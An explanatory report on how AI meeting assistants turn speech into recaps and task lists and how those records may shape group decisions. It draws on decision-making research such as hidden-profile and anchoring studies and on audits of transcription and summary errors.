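# How AI Meeting Summaries and Automatic Task Assignment Affect Group Decisions

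## How AI meeting assistants turn talk into summaries and tasks

An AI meeting assistant is software that transcribes a meeting and produces notes, a summary or a list of tasks. Zoom introduced its generative assistant, AI Companion, in 2023 and an upgraded version called ZoomMate in 2026, according to IT-Online's *Zoom positions for the future, says GlobalData* (2026). Google (2024) added "Take notes for me" to its Meet calls in August 2024. Microsoft Teams offers a recap after meetings and an agent called Facilitator that works during them. A recap is an AI-written account of a meeting that participants and absentees read during or after it. It usually includes action items, which are tasks arising from the meeting, most with an owner and a due date.

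Whoever wrote the minutes has always had some influence over what a group later believed it had agreed. AI assistants now produce that record within minutes, often for meetings that previously had none. Whether this changes what groups decide is hard to establish because people tend to conflate three questions: what the AI record gets wrong, whether anyone notices, and whether the decision changes. A group may notice and dismiss a serious error in a recap, while a fully accurate recap can still tip a close decision because it lists one option first.

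### From a spoken sentence to an entry in a task list

Suppose that Serena says in a project meeting, "I will finish this by Friday." *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* (Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues, 2025) uses that sentence to illustrate a recap system that the team built and tried out with seven Microsoft employees. The paper describes the system's design stage by stage, so we can use it to follow what happens to Serena's words.

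Meeting assistants first convert speech to text. Zoom describes this step as the basis for captions, saved transcripts, summaries and action items, so a misheard word can end up in all of them. If the software writes "I can finish" for "I can't finish", later steps can recover the meaning only from context. Audits of real transcripts would be needed to show how often this happens. Participants who have captions open can notice the error as it occurs, and Zoom lets them scroll back through the previous three minutes. They can't save the captions, so checking later requires a transcript or recording.

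Since October 2026, Teams organisers have been able to get an AI summary without keeping a transcript, a setting Microsoft lists as launched (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft also told administrators that this kind of recap leaves no recording (Microsoft, 2026). This suits organisations whose compliance rules discourage storing transcripts. But if Serena disputes her deadline a week later, Teams may have a summary of what she promised and no transcript or recording to check it against.

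Which parts of a meeting the assistant draws on is also a choice. *Keep meetings focused and productive with Facilitator in Teams* (Rustemeyer, 2025) listed as a known limitation that Facilitator's notes drew only on the transcript, not the meeting chat. If a colleague typed "we can't afford this" into the chat, perhaps to avoid interrupting, the notes could not include the objection unless somebody also said it aloud.

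Next, the system has to identify who said what. This is fairly easy when each person joins from their own device, because the platform can match the sound to an account. When people share a conference-room microphone, the software must tell their voices apart, and it may attribute one person's promise to the person sitting next to them. Boston University warns its Zoom users that features that rely on speaker identification, including task assignment, may not work as expected in this setting. The person wrongly named is well placed to spot the mistake if they see the recap.

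Most of what people say in an hour-long meeting does not belong in a summary, so the system must choose what to include. In the design by Asthana and colleagues, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) reads each utterance with some of the talk around it and marks those that look like key points or action items. Its window is 106 tokens (word fragments), based on ten utterances of eight words each at 1.33 tokens per word. The researchers trained the classifier on two collections of labelled meetings, so its choices reflect what annotators considered important in other people's discussions, without input from Serena's team.

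Users of the prototype could click "show context" beside any item and read up to three utterances on either side of it. This is a decent way to check the items the classifier picked, but it doesn't help users find remarks the classifier missed, because the button appears only beside items. Someone has to remember a missed remark and add it by hand.

The same team built a second view that avoids part of this problem. It divides the whole transcript into chapters by topic and writes a note for each run of eight utterances, with the transcript underneath, so every part of the meeting is covered by some note. A note can still leave out a lone objection, but a reader who suspects this knows which part of the transcript to check.

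Once the classifier has marked Serena's sentence, a second model rewrites it, using up to 512 tokens of context. "I will finish this by Friday" becomes "Serena will finish the slides by Friday." The rewriting is meant to let the note stand on its own. But the model took "Serena" from the speaker label and inferred "the slides" from the surrounding talk. If it had inferred "the budget" instead, the note would have read just as smoothly. A model designed to produce short, clean notes may also change the tone, turning "I could probably finish" into "I will finish", which is a firmer promise.

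This two-stage design predates the products now on sale, even though the paper appeared in April 2025. It chains small language models, each trained for one job, whereas current products rely on general language models. Windows Central's *GPT AI is here to revamp your Microsoft Teams meetings* described the Teams recap as GPT-based when it launched, Google's notes come from its Gemini models, and an analyst quoted by IT-Online says Zoom mixes its own models with those of partners such as OpenAI. A general model can select and rewrite in a single pass. This involves the same choices, but there may be no intermediate list of marked utterances to inspect.

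Meeting assistants draw action items from different sources. Zoom Tasks generates them from the meeting summary, so a promise missing from the summary has no obvious way to become a task. Microsoft's Facilitator pulls them from the transcript, which removes one place where a promise can be lost. Microsoft's marketing says this is done "so nothing gets missed", but provides no measurement to support the claim.

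Naming an owner seems easy when someone volunteers, as Serena did, but it is harder when somebody says "we should really call the supplier" and the conversation moves on. A system can leave the owner blank or guess, and its guesses may name some kinds of people more readily than others. Asthana and colleagues gave each action item editable fields for the assignee and the date. Google (2025) introduced "suggested next steps", which users can review, edit and assign to someone. Microsoft's *Create Planner tasks from suggested tasks*, which covers Teams channels rather than meetings, describes suggestions that already have an assignee, with the user adding the due date. This difference matters because someone has to think about who should do the work when the field is empty, whereas a suggested assignee stays in place until somebody objects.

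The last step puts the task on a list that people work from. Tasks that Facilitator captures by itself stay in the meeting notes until a user selects "Accept to sync", which sends them to Planner, Microsoft's task tracker. The user who accepts a task does not have to be its named owner. Tasks that someone requests from Facilitator in the chat sync automatically. Zoom also shows the tasks it has found as awaiting acceptance.

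Acceptance is an important checkpoint because the task then spreads beyond the meeting notes. According to Microsoft's *Add a task list to meeting notes*, a meeting's tasks can appear in people's Planner plans and personal to-do lists, away from the conversation that produced them. Each Teams meeting currently creates its own plan. Microsoft's *Connect Teams meeting to existing Planner Plans* (2026) says users will be able to send meeting tasks to an existing plan, with the rollout scheduled for late December 2026 to January 2027, starting with early release customers. The task for Serena's slides can then appear among tasks that her colleagues typed in themselves.

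### What the products do at the end of 2026

Facilitator now does much more than take notes. It writes notes that participants can edit live during the meeting, and it lists key decisions and open questions. It posts the agenda from the invitation in the chat, or prompts people to set goals if it finds no agenda, and it runs timers. When speakers have mentioned an absent colleague several times, it tags that person in the chat, which may bring in someone nobody in the meeting had decided to call. Rustemeyer explains that it posts a reminder of the decisions made and the questions still open halfway through the meeting and again before the end. The task functions were in public preview for some time, and Microsoft (2025) had marked them as launched by February 2026.

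Small display choices could mislead participants about a meeting's progress. For example, Facilitator puts a checkmark beside an agenda topic once discussion of it has started. A participant who glances at the list and sees "budget" checked could easily think the group has finished discussing it.

Facilitator currently answers factual questions when asked, but Microsoft plans to let it answer without being asked. It would monitor the conversation for unanswered questions and signs of uncertainty, search the web, and post what it finds in the chat. Microsoft (2026) expects this to happen less than once per meeting on average. It has postponed the rollout, which should now run from early February to early March 2027. Someone with the right licence must add Facilitator to the meeting, and users can stop the answers by removing it.

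In April 2026, Google announced a "Decisions" section for its notes, initially in English only, which gives each outcome a status such as Aligned, Needs further discussion, Disagreed or Shelved (Google, 2026). The software now does more to judge where a discussion stands, which is not always clear. If two people approve of a plan and five keep quiet, it still has to pick a label, and "Aligned" and "Needs further discussion" suggest very different next steps.

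Zoom emphasizes what happens after a meeting ends. Its president of product and engineering, Velchamy Sankarlingam, spoke in Zoom (2026) of turning every meeting and call into "a trigger for workflow automation". Zoom followed in June with ZoomMate, which it said connects what people decided to what needs to happen next. Martechvibe's *Zoom Announces the Launch of ZoomMate* says its agents can identify next steps from a meeting and start the follow-up automatically. In October Zoom (2026) announced workflows that turn a meeting summary into work in other tools, such as Zoom Chat or the customer database Salesforce. Users can choose a ready-made workflow or describe what they want in ordinary language. Such a workflow could turn an error in a summary into an error in a customer's file before anyone has read the summary. A live agent that offers answers and tries to keep meetings on track is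 due in the first quarter of 2027.

### Private, shared and live recaps

Who reads a recap, and when, determines what it can affect.

Zoom's *My Notes* describes a personal note-taker whose summaries only the user can open by default, although authorised account administrators may also be able to view them. The summary emphasises what the user wrote down and fills in the rest from the transcript. Two people can therefore leave the same meeting with different AI-written accounts, each giving more weight to what its owner found important, and have no occasion to correct each other's. The tool also works in meetings on other companies' platforms, where the host has no Zoom control to prevent it.

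A recap that the organiser shares after the meeting gives the group a common text, but someone still controls it. In Zoom, the host gets the first email with a link to the summary and can edit, share or delete it, as Stony Brook University's *Sharing Zoom AI Companion Meeting Summaries* explains. The New School's *How to Use Meeting Summary with AI Companion* notes that only the host's email includes the option to edit. In Google Meet, the host chooses whether the notes go to all invited guests, only to invited guests inside the organisation, or only to hosts and co-hosts. Google counts everyone on the calendar entry as invited, including people who didn't attend. Those absentees are probably the readers least able to spot an error, since they have no memory of the meeting to check the text against. If someone turned on the transcript, Google's notes link to the matching passages, which can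 help them check.

A shared recap arrives after the group has made its decision, but it can still change what people remember, which tasks they carry out, and where the next meeting starts.

Live notes affect a decision that is still open. Facilitator shows its notes to the group during the discussion, a few minutes behind the conversation, and its halfway reminder states what the group has decided while the group can still change its mind. Meet instead lets participants open the notes taken so far, and latecomers can read a "Summary so far". Someone who arrives twenty minutes late and reads that summary will form a first view of the dispute from it, and may then vote. Live notes are also the easiest kind to correct because the people who know what they meant are all present, although they are busy talking and not all of them can see the notes. External participants have no access to Facilitator's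 notes, so a client in a negotiation cannot contest a line that the other side is reading.

### Terms for what happens to people and decisions

Imagine a team choosing between two suppliers, with an assistant taking live notes.

*Automation bias* means relying on an automated output instead of checking other available information. For example, a manager who missed a discussion approves a purchase based on the recap without checking the transcript, which is one click away. This is automation bias even if the recap is right and no harm follows, because the term describes how the manager reached the decision.

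An *omission error* is a person's failure to act on a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose an engineer mentions that the cheaper supplier's safety certificate expires in March. The notes list three open questions but not the certificate, so nobody follows it up, even though everyone heard the engineer. The missing item is left-out content, and it leads to an omission error when people treat the list as complete and fail to act.

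A *commission error* is following a wrong automated output despite contrary information. For example, a recap wrongly assigns the slides to Tom. He clearly remembers Serena offering to make them, but he looks at the task list and makes them himself.

*Steering* is a change in what a group decides, compared with what it would have decided without the AI or with a different AI output, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, if the live notes present the cheaper supplier's advantages first and at greater length, the team may pick that supplier when it would otherwise have picked the other, even if every line in the notes is true. Steering can also do good, as it would if the notes had kept the certificate in view and the team had changed its mind because of it. Tom's slides involve an error and a person who went along with it, but they are not a case of steering because the choice of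 supplier stays the same. Nobody can identify steering from a single transcript, because that requires knowing what the group would have decided otherwise. Researchers have to run many groups, vary what the AI shows them, and see whether the decisions differ.

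## Theory: why the record of a discussion can change its outcome

Decades before software began writing meeting records, psychologists and economists had described most of the ways a record could influence a group's decisions. Groups dwell on facts that everyone already knows. People shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen, and the order and wording of options affect which one they choose. Minutes can also influence a group after the meeting, because people consult them when they disagree about what happened. Little of this research involved AI notes, so it gives reasons to expect that AI recaps influence decisions but doesn't show that they do.

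### Facts that everyone knows crowd out facts that one person knows

Suppose Serena, Tom and Priya are the team choosing between two suppliers. Supplier A is cheaper and delivers faster, and all three know this. Supplier B has three advantages, but each person knows only one. Serena knows that its parts rarely fail, Tom knows that it offers a longer warranty, and Priya knows that it can double an order at short notice. If every advantage counts equally, each person alone prefers A, by two advantages to one. If they pooled what they know, they would prefer B, by three to two.

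A hidden profile is a group task in which members can identify the best option only if they pool facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave such a task to university students, who met in groups of four to choose among three candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. The researchers divided the same facts among the members of another 38 groups, so each member saw only two of the best candidate's eight good points. Only 18% of those groups chose the best candidate, although the researchers had told everyone that other members might know things they did not.

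Stasser and Titus gave two reasons to expect this. People tend to argue for the option they already like, and a fact that several people know is more likely to come up because any of them can mention it. The second reason can be illustrated with the supplier team. If each person independently mentions any fact they know with probability p, a fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, and a fact that only one person knows comes up with probability p. When p is 0.5, these probabilities are 87.5% and 50%. The team would then hear, on average, 1.75 of A's advantages and 1.5 of B's, so the discussion would favour A. B comes out ahead on average only if p is above about 63%.

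Later studies found the same pattern. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) pooled 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. In hidden-profile tasks, the bias toward discussing shared facts had a correlation of 0.69, where zero would mean equal time for shared and unshared facts. The correlation was 0.86 when the task had no demonstrably correct answer, as is probably the case in most business meetings, though only four studies used such tasks. Paying people for choosing the best candidate doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In a study by Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, groups paid this way still chose the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

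If everyone in the supplier meeting states everything they know once, the team hears each of A's advantages three times and each of B's once. If an AI assistant then writes the recap, its content depends on how the assistant treats points that only one person made.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages each person knows | 2 | 1 |
| Advantages the three know together | 2 | 3 |
| Times the team hears each advantage | 3 | 1 |
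| Advantages in a recap that keeps only repeated points | 2 | 0 |
| Advantages in a recap that keeps single mentions | 2 | 3 |

Real assistants don't follow such a crude rule, but they might well favour points that several people made, because repetition is a plausible sign of importance. Only audits can establish what they leave out. The recap with only repeated points would contain no false sentences. It would also agree with what all three people thought when they arrived, so they would have little reason to check it. Serena might notice that her remark about reliability is missing and conclude that it wasn't very important.

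A recap that records positions instead of reasons has a similar problem. All three people arrive preferring A, so an assistant that sorts outcomes by agreement, as Google's "Decisions" section does, could reasonably label the choice "Aligned". *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a courtroom example with the same structure, in which everyone knows two incriminating facts but only one person knows each of the three exonerating facts. Combining the individual verdicts produces "guilty", whereas a group that shared all the evidence might decide "not guilty".

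Repetition can also mislead people who have all the facts. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, played individuals a recording about four applicants for a room in a shared flat. One applicant, D, had six good points and two bad ones, while B had three of each. The recording repeated B's good points more than D's, so listeners heard seven favourable statements about B and six about D. People who judged the applicants without repetitions rated D about 14 points above B on a 100-point scale. With the repetitions, B led by one point. B still led, by five points, among people who were warned to ignore the repetitions.

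This matters for assistants that show the same material several times. If a point in Facilitator's live notes also appears in both of its reminders, participants read it two extra times, even if nobody in the meeting repeats it.

The recap that omits B's advantages might still not change the team's decision, because the team might have chosen A anyway. In the 1985 experiment, most groups whose facts were scattered among members failed to choose the best candidate, even without a recap. The recap that keeps facts mentioned only once could make more of a difference, because it could move the team to B.

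The numbers in the supplier and budget examples below illustrate how a mechanism works. They are not estimates of how often or how much real recaps influence group decisions.

### A number in the notes can pull a budget toward it

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to a number they started from. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) demonstrated it by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number the wheel landed on. Then they asked for an exact figure. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A number in a meeting recap deserves more attention than a number from a wheel, because somebody in the meeting proposed it for a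 reason.

Anchoring can persist when people decide as a group. In three studies, de Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu (2018) found that cooperative groups were susceptible to anchors. The effect was weaker when groups had to account for how they reached their decision, or when their members were competing. The anchor worked by influencing individual preferences early on, and the researchers found no evidence that it distorted the exchange of information. This suggests that a figure in live notes matters most if people see it before they have settled on a figure of their own. Meub and Proeger (2017), in *Are groups ‘less behavioral’?*, found that groups reduced anchoring on factual questions but were as biased as individuals when they estimated probabilities or valued goods. Setting a budget share is probably more like valuing a good than answering a factual question.

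Suppose Serena, Tom and Priya are deciding what share of a budget to spend on training. Serena proposes 20%, Tom 30% and Priya 70%, for an average of 40%. The recap restates only Priya's figure, and the other two each move a fifth of the way toward it. Serena goes from 20% to 30% and Tom from 30% to 38%, which raises the average to 46%. The gap between the highest and lowest proposals falls from 50 points to 40, so the recap would count as a success if it were judged by how much it reduced disagreement.

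Other recaps would have reduced disagreement just as much. The table below assumes that everyone moves a fifth of the way toward whichever number the recap restates.

| Number restated | Serena | Tom | Priya | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| 70 (Priya's) | 30 | 38 | 70 | 46 | 40 |
| 20 (Serena's) | 20 | 28 | 60 | 36 | 40 |
| 40 (the average) | 24 | 32 | 64 | 40 | 40 |

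Each of these recaps would be accurate, and the choice among them moves the budget by up to ten percentage points.

Researchers who study advice measure this movement as the *weight of advice*, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Serena's weight is (30 − 20) / (70 − 20), or 0.2. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets and found an average weight of 0.32 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 0.37 for neutral and 0.48 for high. When the recap restates 70, the team's average becomes 40 + 30w, where w is the weight, so a weight of 0.37 would take the average to about 51.

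Those weights may not apply directly to a meeting, because most of the studies involved anonymous advisers, and Bailey and colleagues excluded decisions by groups. Serena has already heard Priya argue for 70 and may have rejected her reasons, so reading the number again might barely change her view. An average weight can also hide very different responses, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out. In a team of three, it matters whether everyone shifts a little or one person changes sides.

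### The order and wording of options

A recap lists items in some order, and a group that works down the list adopts that order as its agenda. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, argued that under some circumstances someone can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. Their interest was partly practical, because they belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on the size and make-up of its fleet.

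A standard voting puzzle shows how this can happen. Suppose Serena prefers A to B to C, Tom prefers B to C to A, and Priya prefers C to A to B. They vote on two options, then vote between the winner and the third. If they start with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B against C, the final winner is A, and if they start with A against C, it is B. Nobody's preferences change, but each order produces a different result. An assistant that lists the open questions could set this order without anyone deciding on it. The problem does not arise when one option would beat each of the others head to head, as long as people vote for what they prefer.

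The order of arguments may matter even without a series of votes. In *Anchoring in Deliberations*, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018) built a mathematical model of a group whose members are rational within limits, and found that any consensus depended on the order in which members spoke. Someone who joins a Google Meet call late and opens "Summary so far" reads the arguments in the summary's order, which may differ from the order in which people made them.

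Wording can change a choice too, as Tversky and Kahneman (1981) showed in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*. In their best-known problem, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most respondents preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same programmes were described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, most preferred the gamble.

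Assistants that rewrite what people said make similar choices. If Tom says that supplier B delivers one order in ten late, a recap could accurately state that B delivers 90% of its orders on time. This may have little effect on people who heard Tom, since they have both versions, but a manager who missed the meeting and approves the contract from the recap has only the 90% figure.

### Minutes become the group's memory

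In 1991, the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson described organisational memory as stored information from an organisation's past that people can use in present decisions. Minutes are one example. If Serena and Tom remember a meeting differently a month later, they will probably check the minutes. The person whose memory matches them will have the stronger case, even if the other is right, because the other has only a recollection as evidence.

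This kind of steering can happen across two meetings. In a hypothetical example, the team chooses supplier B in March on condition that the supplier renews its safety certificate, but the recap reads "The team chose supplier B." In May, Priya asks about the certificate. Tom opens the recap, finds no condition, and the team signs the contract. The recap changed the May decision by altering what the team believed it had agreed in March.

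People need help remembering meetings because discussion can bias their memory toward the option the group chose. Stasser and Titus asked participants to write down what they remembered about the candidates before and after the discussion. When the facts were scattered among members, they recalled more of the winner's good points after the discussion, even though most had read those points beforehand. When everyone had read everything, members recalled fewer of the winner's drawbacks after the discussion. A written list of drawbacks could preserve the ones members forget, but a recap that lists only the reasons for the decision would reinforce their one-sided memory.

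Many committees approve the minutes at their next meeting, which gives everyone a set time to object to errors. When an AI recap arrives by email, there is no such time unless the group adds one.

### Why a recap might improve the decision

The research on hidden profiles also supports the opposite prediction. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts all members already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch likewise found a correlation of 0.50 between discussing unshared information and team performance, compared with 0.32 for sharing information openly in general. A recap that kept B's three advantages would put this kind of information in front of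 the team in one place.

A recap could also reduce the advantage of people who talk a lot. In conversation, a director can make the same point four times while a junior colleague makes a better one once. A recap that gives each point one line removes the repetitions. This may work better than asking people to ignore them, since that warning had little effect in the flat-share experiment. The benefit depends on the assistant including the junior colleague's remark.

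The main limit is that a recap can include only what people said. If each member of the supplier team mentions half of what they know, even a complete recap will contain fewer of B's advantages than A's on average. Even having all the facts may not be enough for a group to choose correctly. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in *Process gains in group decision making* that groups would not solve every hidden profile even without faulty group processes. Experiments with AI are consistent with both limits. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* that an AI facilitator increased information sharing without significantly changing decisions. However, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) found in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* that decisions were more accurate when the AI held all the facts from the start.

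Human minute-takers also choose what to record, so it would be unfair to compare an AI recap only with a perfect record. A secretary may soften an objection to the boss's plan, or write up a favourite proposal at greater length. But the secretary may also know that a remark was a joke, or that a vague phrase refers to last month's argument, which an AI assistant could easily miss. For many meetings, the realistic alternative to an AI recap is no notes, or notes by a participant who has to stop talking to write them.

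Two differences could still make AI notes more influential than human minutes. Human minutes usually arrive after the meeting, whereas live AI notes can appear while people are forming their preferences, which is when anchors seem to have their effect. Human note-takers also differ, and colleagues can learn to allow for a particular person's slant. If the same model writes notes for thousands of teams and tends to omit certain kinds of remarks, that tendency will affect all of them, and a single team would struggle to spot it from its own meetings.

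### How to tell the two predictions apart

A recap could both supply useful facts and give some of them too much weight, so just comparing groups with and without recaps would not separate the two effects. Researchers could give many groups the same hidden profile, record each member's preference before the discussion, and then randomly assign the groups to receive no recap, a recap of every fact that members had stated, or a recap of only the repeated points. If recaps help by drawing attention to overlooked facts, groups with the complete recap should choose the best option more often than groups with none.

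A more informative test keeps the facts the same and changes the emphasis. Two complete recaps could list the same five advantages, one starting with supplier A's and the other with supplier B's. If people use recaps only as a source of facts, both sets of groups should choose B equally often. If more groups choose whichever supplier comes first, the order is affecting their choice regardless of the merits. In the budget example, every group would see all three proposals, but the recap would highlight 20 for some groups and 70 for others, and the test would compare their final budgets. Agreement within the groups would be a poor measure, because it can rise by the same amount whichever number is highlighted.

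Task difficulty also affects how much harm a study can detect. If only 18% of groups solve a hidden profile unaided, a misleading recap can't lower that rate by much, and researchers could mistake the small drop for evidence that the recap is harmless. A task that about half of groups solve without a recap would leave room for the rate to rise or fall.

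## Audits of transcripts and summaries: what is lost and whose views survive

A recap can help or harm the supplier team, depending on which remarks it keeps. Researchers can check this without assembling a group, by comparing what an AI wrote with what people said. These audits measure errors in the record, but nobody in them reads the record and makes a decision. Experiments with readers are therefore needed to show whether the record steers people and whether they catch the errors.

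### How many words speech recognisers get wrong

Researchers usually score a transcript by its *word error rate* (WER). They line it up with a careful human transcript and count the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). They then divide the total by the number of words in the human transcript (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If Serena says "I can't finish by Friday" and the software writes "I can finish by Friday", it has substituted one word out of five, so the WER is 20%. The WER would also be 20% if the software wrote "I can't finish on Friday", which would do little harm. The rate can exceed 100% if the software inserts enough extra words.

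Some of the newest figures for meetings come from *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a study by Otter.ai, which sells a meeting assistant. The team had AI models script 2,126 meetings at invented organisations and turned the scripts into audio with synthetic voices, so it knew exactly what each speaker had said. From the audio alone, a system built on OpenAI models had a WER of 16.2% and one built on Google's Gemini 3 models had a WER of 9.9%. The meetings averaged about 2,900 words and 16 minutes, so these rates amount to roughly 470 and 290 word errors per meeting.

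People identified the invented transcripts only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But speech in real rooms can be harder to transcribe than synthetic audio. An earlier research competition, NOTSOFAR-1, used recordings of 315 real meetings. According to the newsletter *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something*, the winning system got about 22% of the words wrong when a single device recorded the room, and about 11% with several microphones.

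An overall error rate doesn't show which words were wrong. In the test by Porada and colleagues, the OpenAI system recovered 68% of the numbers from audio alone, while the Gemini system recovered 96%. When the researchers gave both systems other material from the organisation, such as slides, emails and samples of each speaker's voice, the OpenAI system recovered 88% of the numbers, although its WER fell by less than two points. This matters to a group setting a budget, since "seventeen" in place of "seventy" is a single word error but could put a very different anchor in the notes.

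Transcripts can also omit hesitations. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites a finding that Whisper, a speech recogniser OpenAI released in 2022, correctly transcribed only 56% of disfluent words, including fillers such as "um". A transcript without hesitations is easier to read, but a colleague who reads Serena's "I could finish by Friday" loses a sign that she was unsure.

### Accents and dialects

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to *TRIDENT* (2025). Those systems are now old, and larger models trained on more speech may have closed the gap.

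Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this assumption on 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, using eight sets of recordings. For each set, they measured the gap between the WER for a standard accent and the WER for the accent with the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream US English and Vietnamese-accented English. The gap narrowed reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. The error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose between generations of systems, by as much as 65 points.

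The researchers attribute this partly to what developers choose to test. Only 12 of 61 evaluations in the technical reports for these systems considered accent diversity, so a developer could make a system worse for some speakers without seeing it in the results.

These gaps overstate the typical difference, because the researchers picked the worst-served accent in each set. Many of the recordings were also of people reading aloud, for example from *The Little Prince*, rather than talking as they would in a meeting. But the gaps seem to persist in conversation. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) used conversations in the style of customer service calls, and for several models the best and worst accents differed by more than 10 points. Error rates were consistently higher for speakers with Singaporean, Chinese, Scottish and Indian accents than for speakers of Australian or general American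 English. Models with better average scores did not have smaller relative gaps.

If errors are independent, a 20-word remark has about a 36% chance of being transcribed perfectly at a word error rate of 5%, and about a 4% chance at 15%. Most errors would be harmless, and the model that writes the summary can repair many of them from context. Some loss is still likely, and it would fall repeatedly on the colleague with the higher error rate. To measure it, researchers would have to follow the same remarks, spoken in different accents, from the audio to the summary.

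Developers can reduce these errors by collecting the right recordings. *TRIDENT* describes work on Jamaican Patois in which the large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 89%, while a smaller version trained further on Patois had a rate of 30%.

### Invented words and wrong speakers

Speech recognisers sometimes write down words that nobody spoke. A 2024 study of Whisper by Koenecke and colleagues found that this happened more in recordings with more non-speech, according to *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something*. Meetings have many pauses, for instance while someone looks for a slide. Assistants can cut out silence before transcribing, which should reduce the risk. The 2024 finding doesn't show how often current products make this error.

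Such an invention would barely change the usual score. Ten invented words in a 2,900-word meeting add about a third of a percentage point to the WER. If those words are a false statement that the team approved the contract, they could matter more than all the other errors in the transcript.

Labelling speakers is still hard when the software has only a shared recording. Porada and colleagues measured how consistently their systems identified the same person from one meeting to the next. From audio alone, the rate was 22% for the OpenAI system and 27% for the Gemini system. With voice samples and the other material, the rates rose to 48% and 35%. Recognizing people across meetings is harder than telling voices apart within a single call, and it matters less when everyone joins from their own device.

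Poor speaker identification carries over into the task list. The Gemini system named the right owner for only 7% of action items from audio alone and 63% with the extra material, perhaps because the audio gave it no names to attach to the voices. It had the lower word error rate of the two systems throughout, so an accurate transcript does not guarantee that the right person gets the task.

### How annotators classify errors in summaries

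Much of the research on meeting summaries uses QMSum, a collection of transcripts from staged product-design meetings, academic research meetings and parliamentary committees in Wales and Canada. In *What's Wrong?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2025), graduate students checked 200 summaries of these meetings for nine types of error.

| Error type | What annotators looked for | Summaries with it |
|---|---|---|
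| Total omission | A relevant topic or key point is absent | 161 |
| Redundancy | Repetition that doesn't help the reader | 160 |
| Partial omission | An important topic appears without enough detail | 159 |
| Coreference | A statement has the wrong speaker, or a reference is unclear | 153 |
| Language | Wording is wrong, ungrammatical or ambiguous | 150 |
| Incoherence | Sentences don't follow from one another | 148 |
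| Structure | Topics or events are in the wrong order | 145 |
| Hallucination | Content misrepresents the meeting or was never in it | 143 |
| Irrelevance | Content has little to do with the meeting's main topics | 137 |

Three annotators judged each summary, answering yes or no for each type of error and giving their reasons. They spent an average of 37 minutes on a summary. Their agreement averaged 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed more on total omissions (0.83) than on irrelevance (0.72), perhaps because people who weren't at a meeting may disagree about its purpose.

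One summary in the collection, written by an older model called DialogLED, covers the kick-off meeting for a new remote control. According to it, the industrial designer "introduced the group as the project manager" and the team chose its favourite animal. Annotators found every type of error in it except irrelevance, and a participant would probably have noticed that something was wrong. Summaries by general language models had subtler faults, such as including material of little relevance.

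These counts do not measure how often today's assistants make errors. The researchers assembled the collection to test whether software could detect errors, added 31 error-free summaries for comparison, and used models that are now several generations old.

### Where the 97% figure comes from

The claim that 97% of AI meeting summaries miss information comes from Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024), in *What's under the hood*. They had five models summarise the same 35 QMSum meetings, and four graduate students checked the results. The table shows how many of each model's 35 summaries left out or invented content.

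| Model | Left-out content | Invented content |
|---|---|---|
| LED | 31 (89%) | 9 (26%) |
| DialogLED | 33 (94%) | 8 (23%) |
| PEGASUS-X | 34 (97%) | 13 (37%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 34 (97%) | 5 (14%) |
| Zephyr | 34 (97%) | 8 (23%) |

The 97% is therefore the share of summaries that annotators faulted for omissions, not the share of information that was missing. Annotators marked a summary if it left out crucial information or gave too little detail about an important point, so a summary could mention every topic and still count. The prompts for GPT-3.5 and Zephyr also encouraged short answers, since the researchers split each transcript into chunks and asked for a "TL;DR" of each. QMSum's human-written summaries average about 70 words in this study, for meetings of about 9,000 words.

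A summary fails this yes-or-no test if it lacks even one important detail, so nearly every model has a failure rate close to 100%. GPT-3.5 got the same score as PEGASUS-X, although PEGASUS-X's summaries contained invented content more than twice as often. A model could improve a great deal and still fail on every summary.

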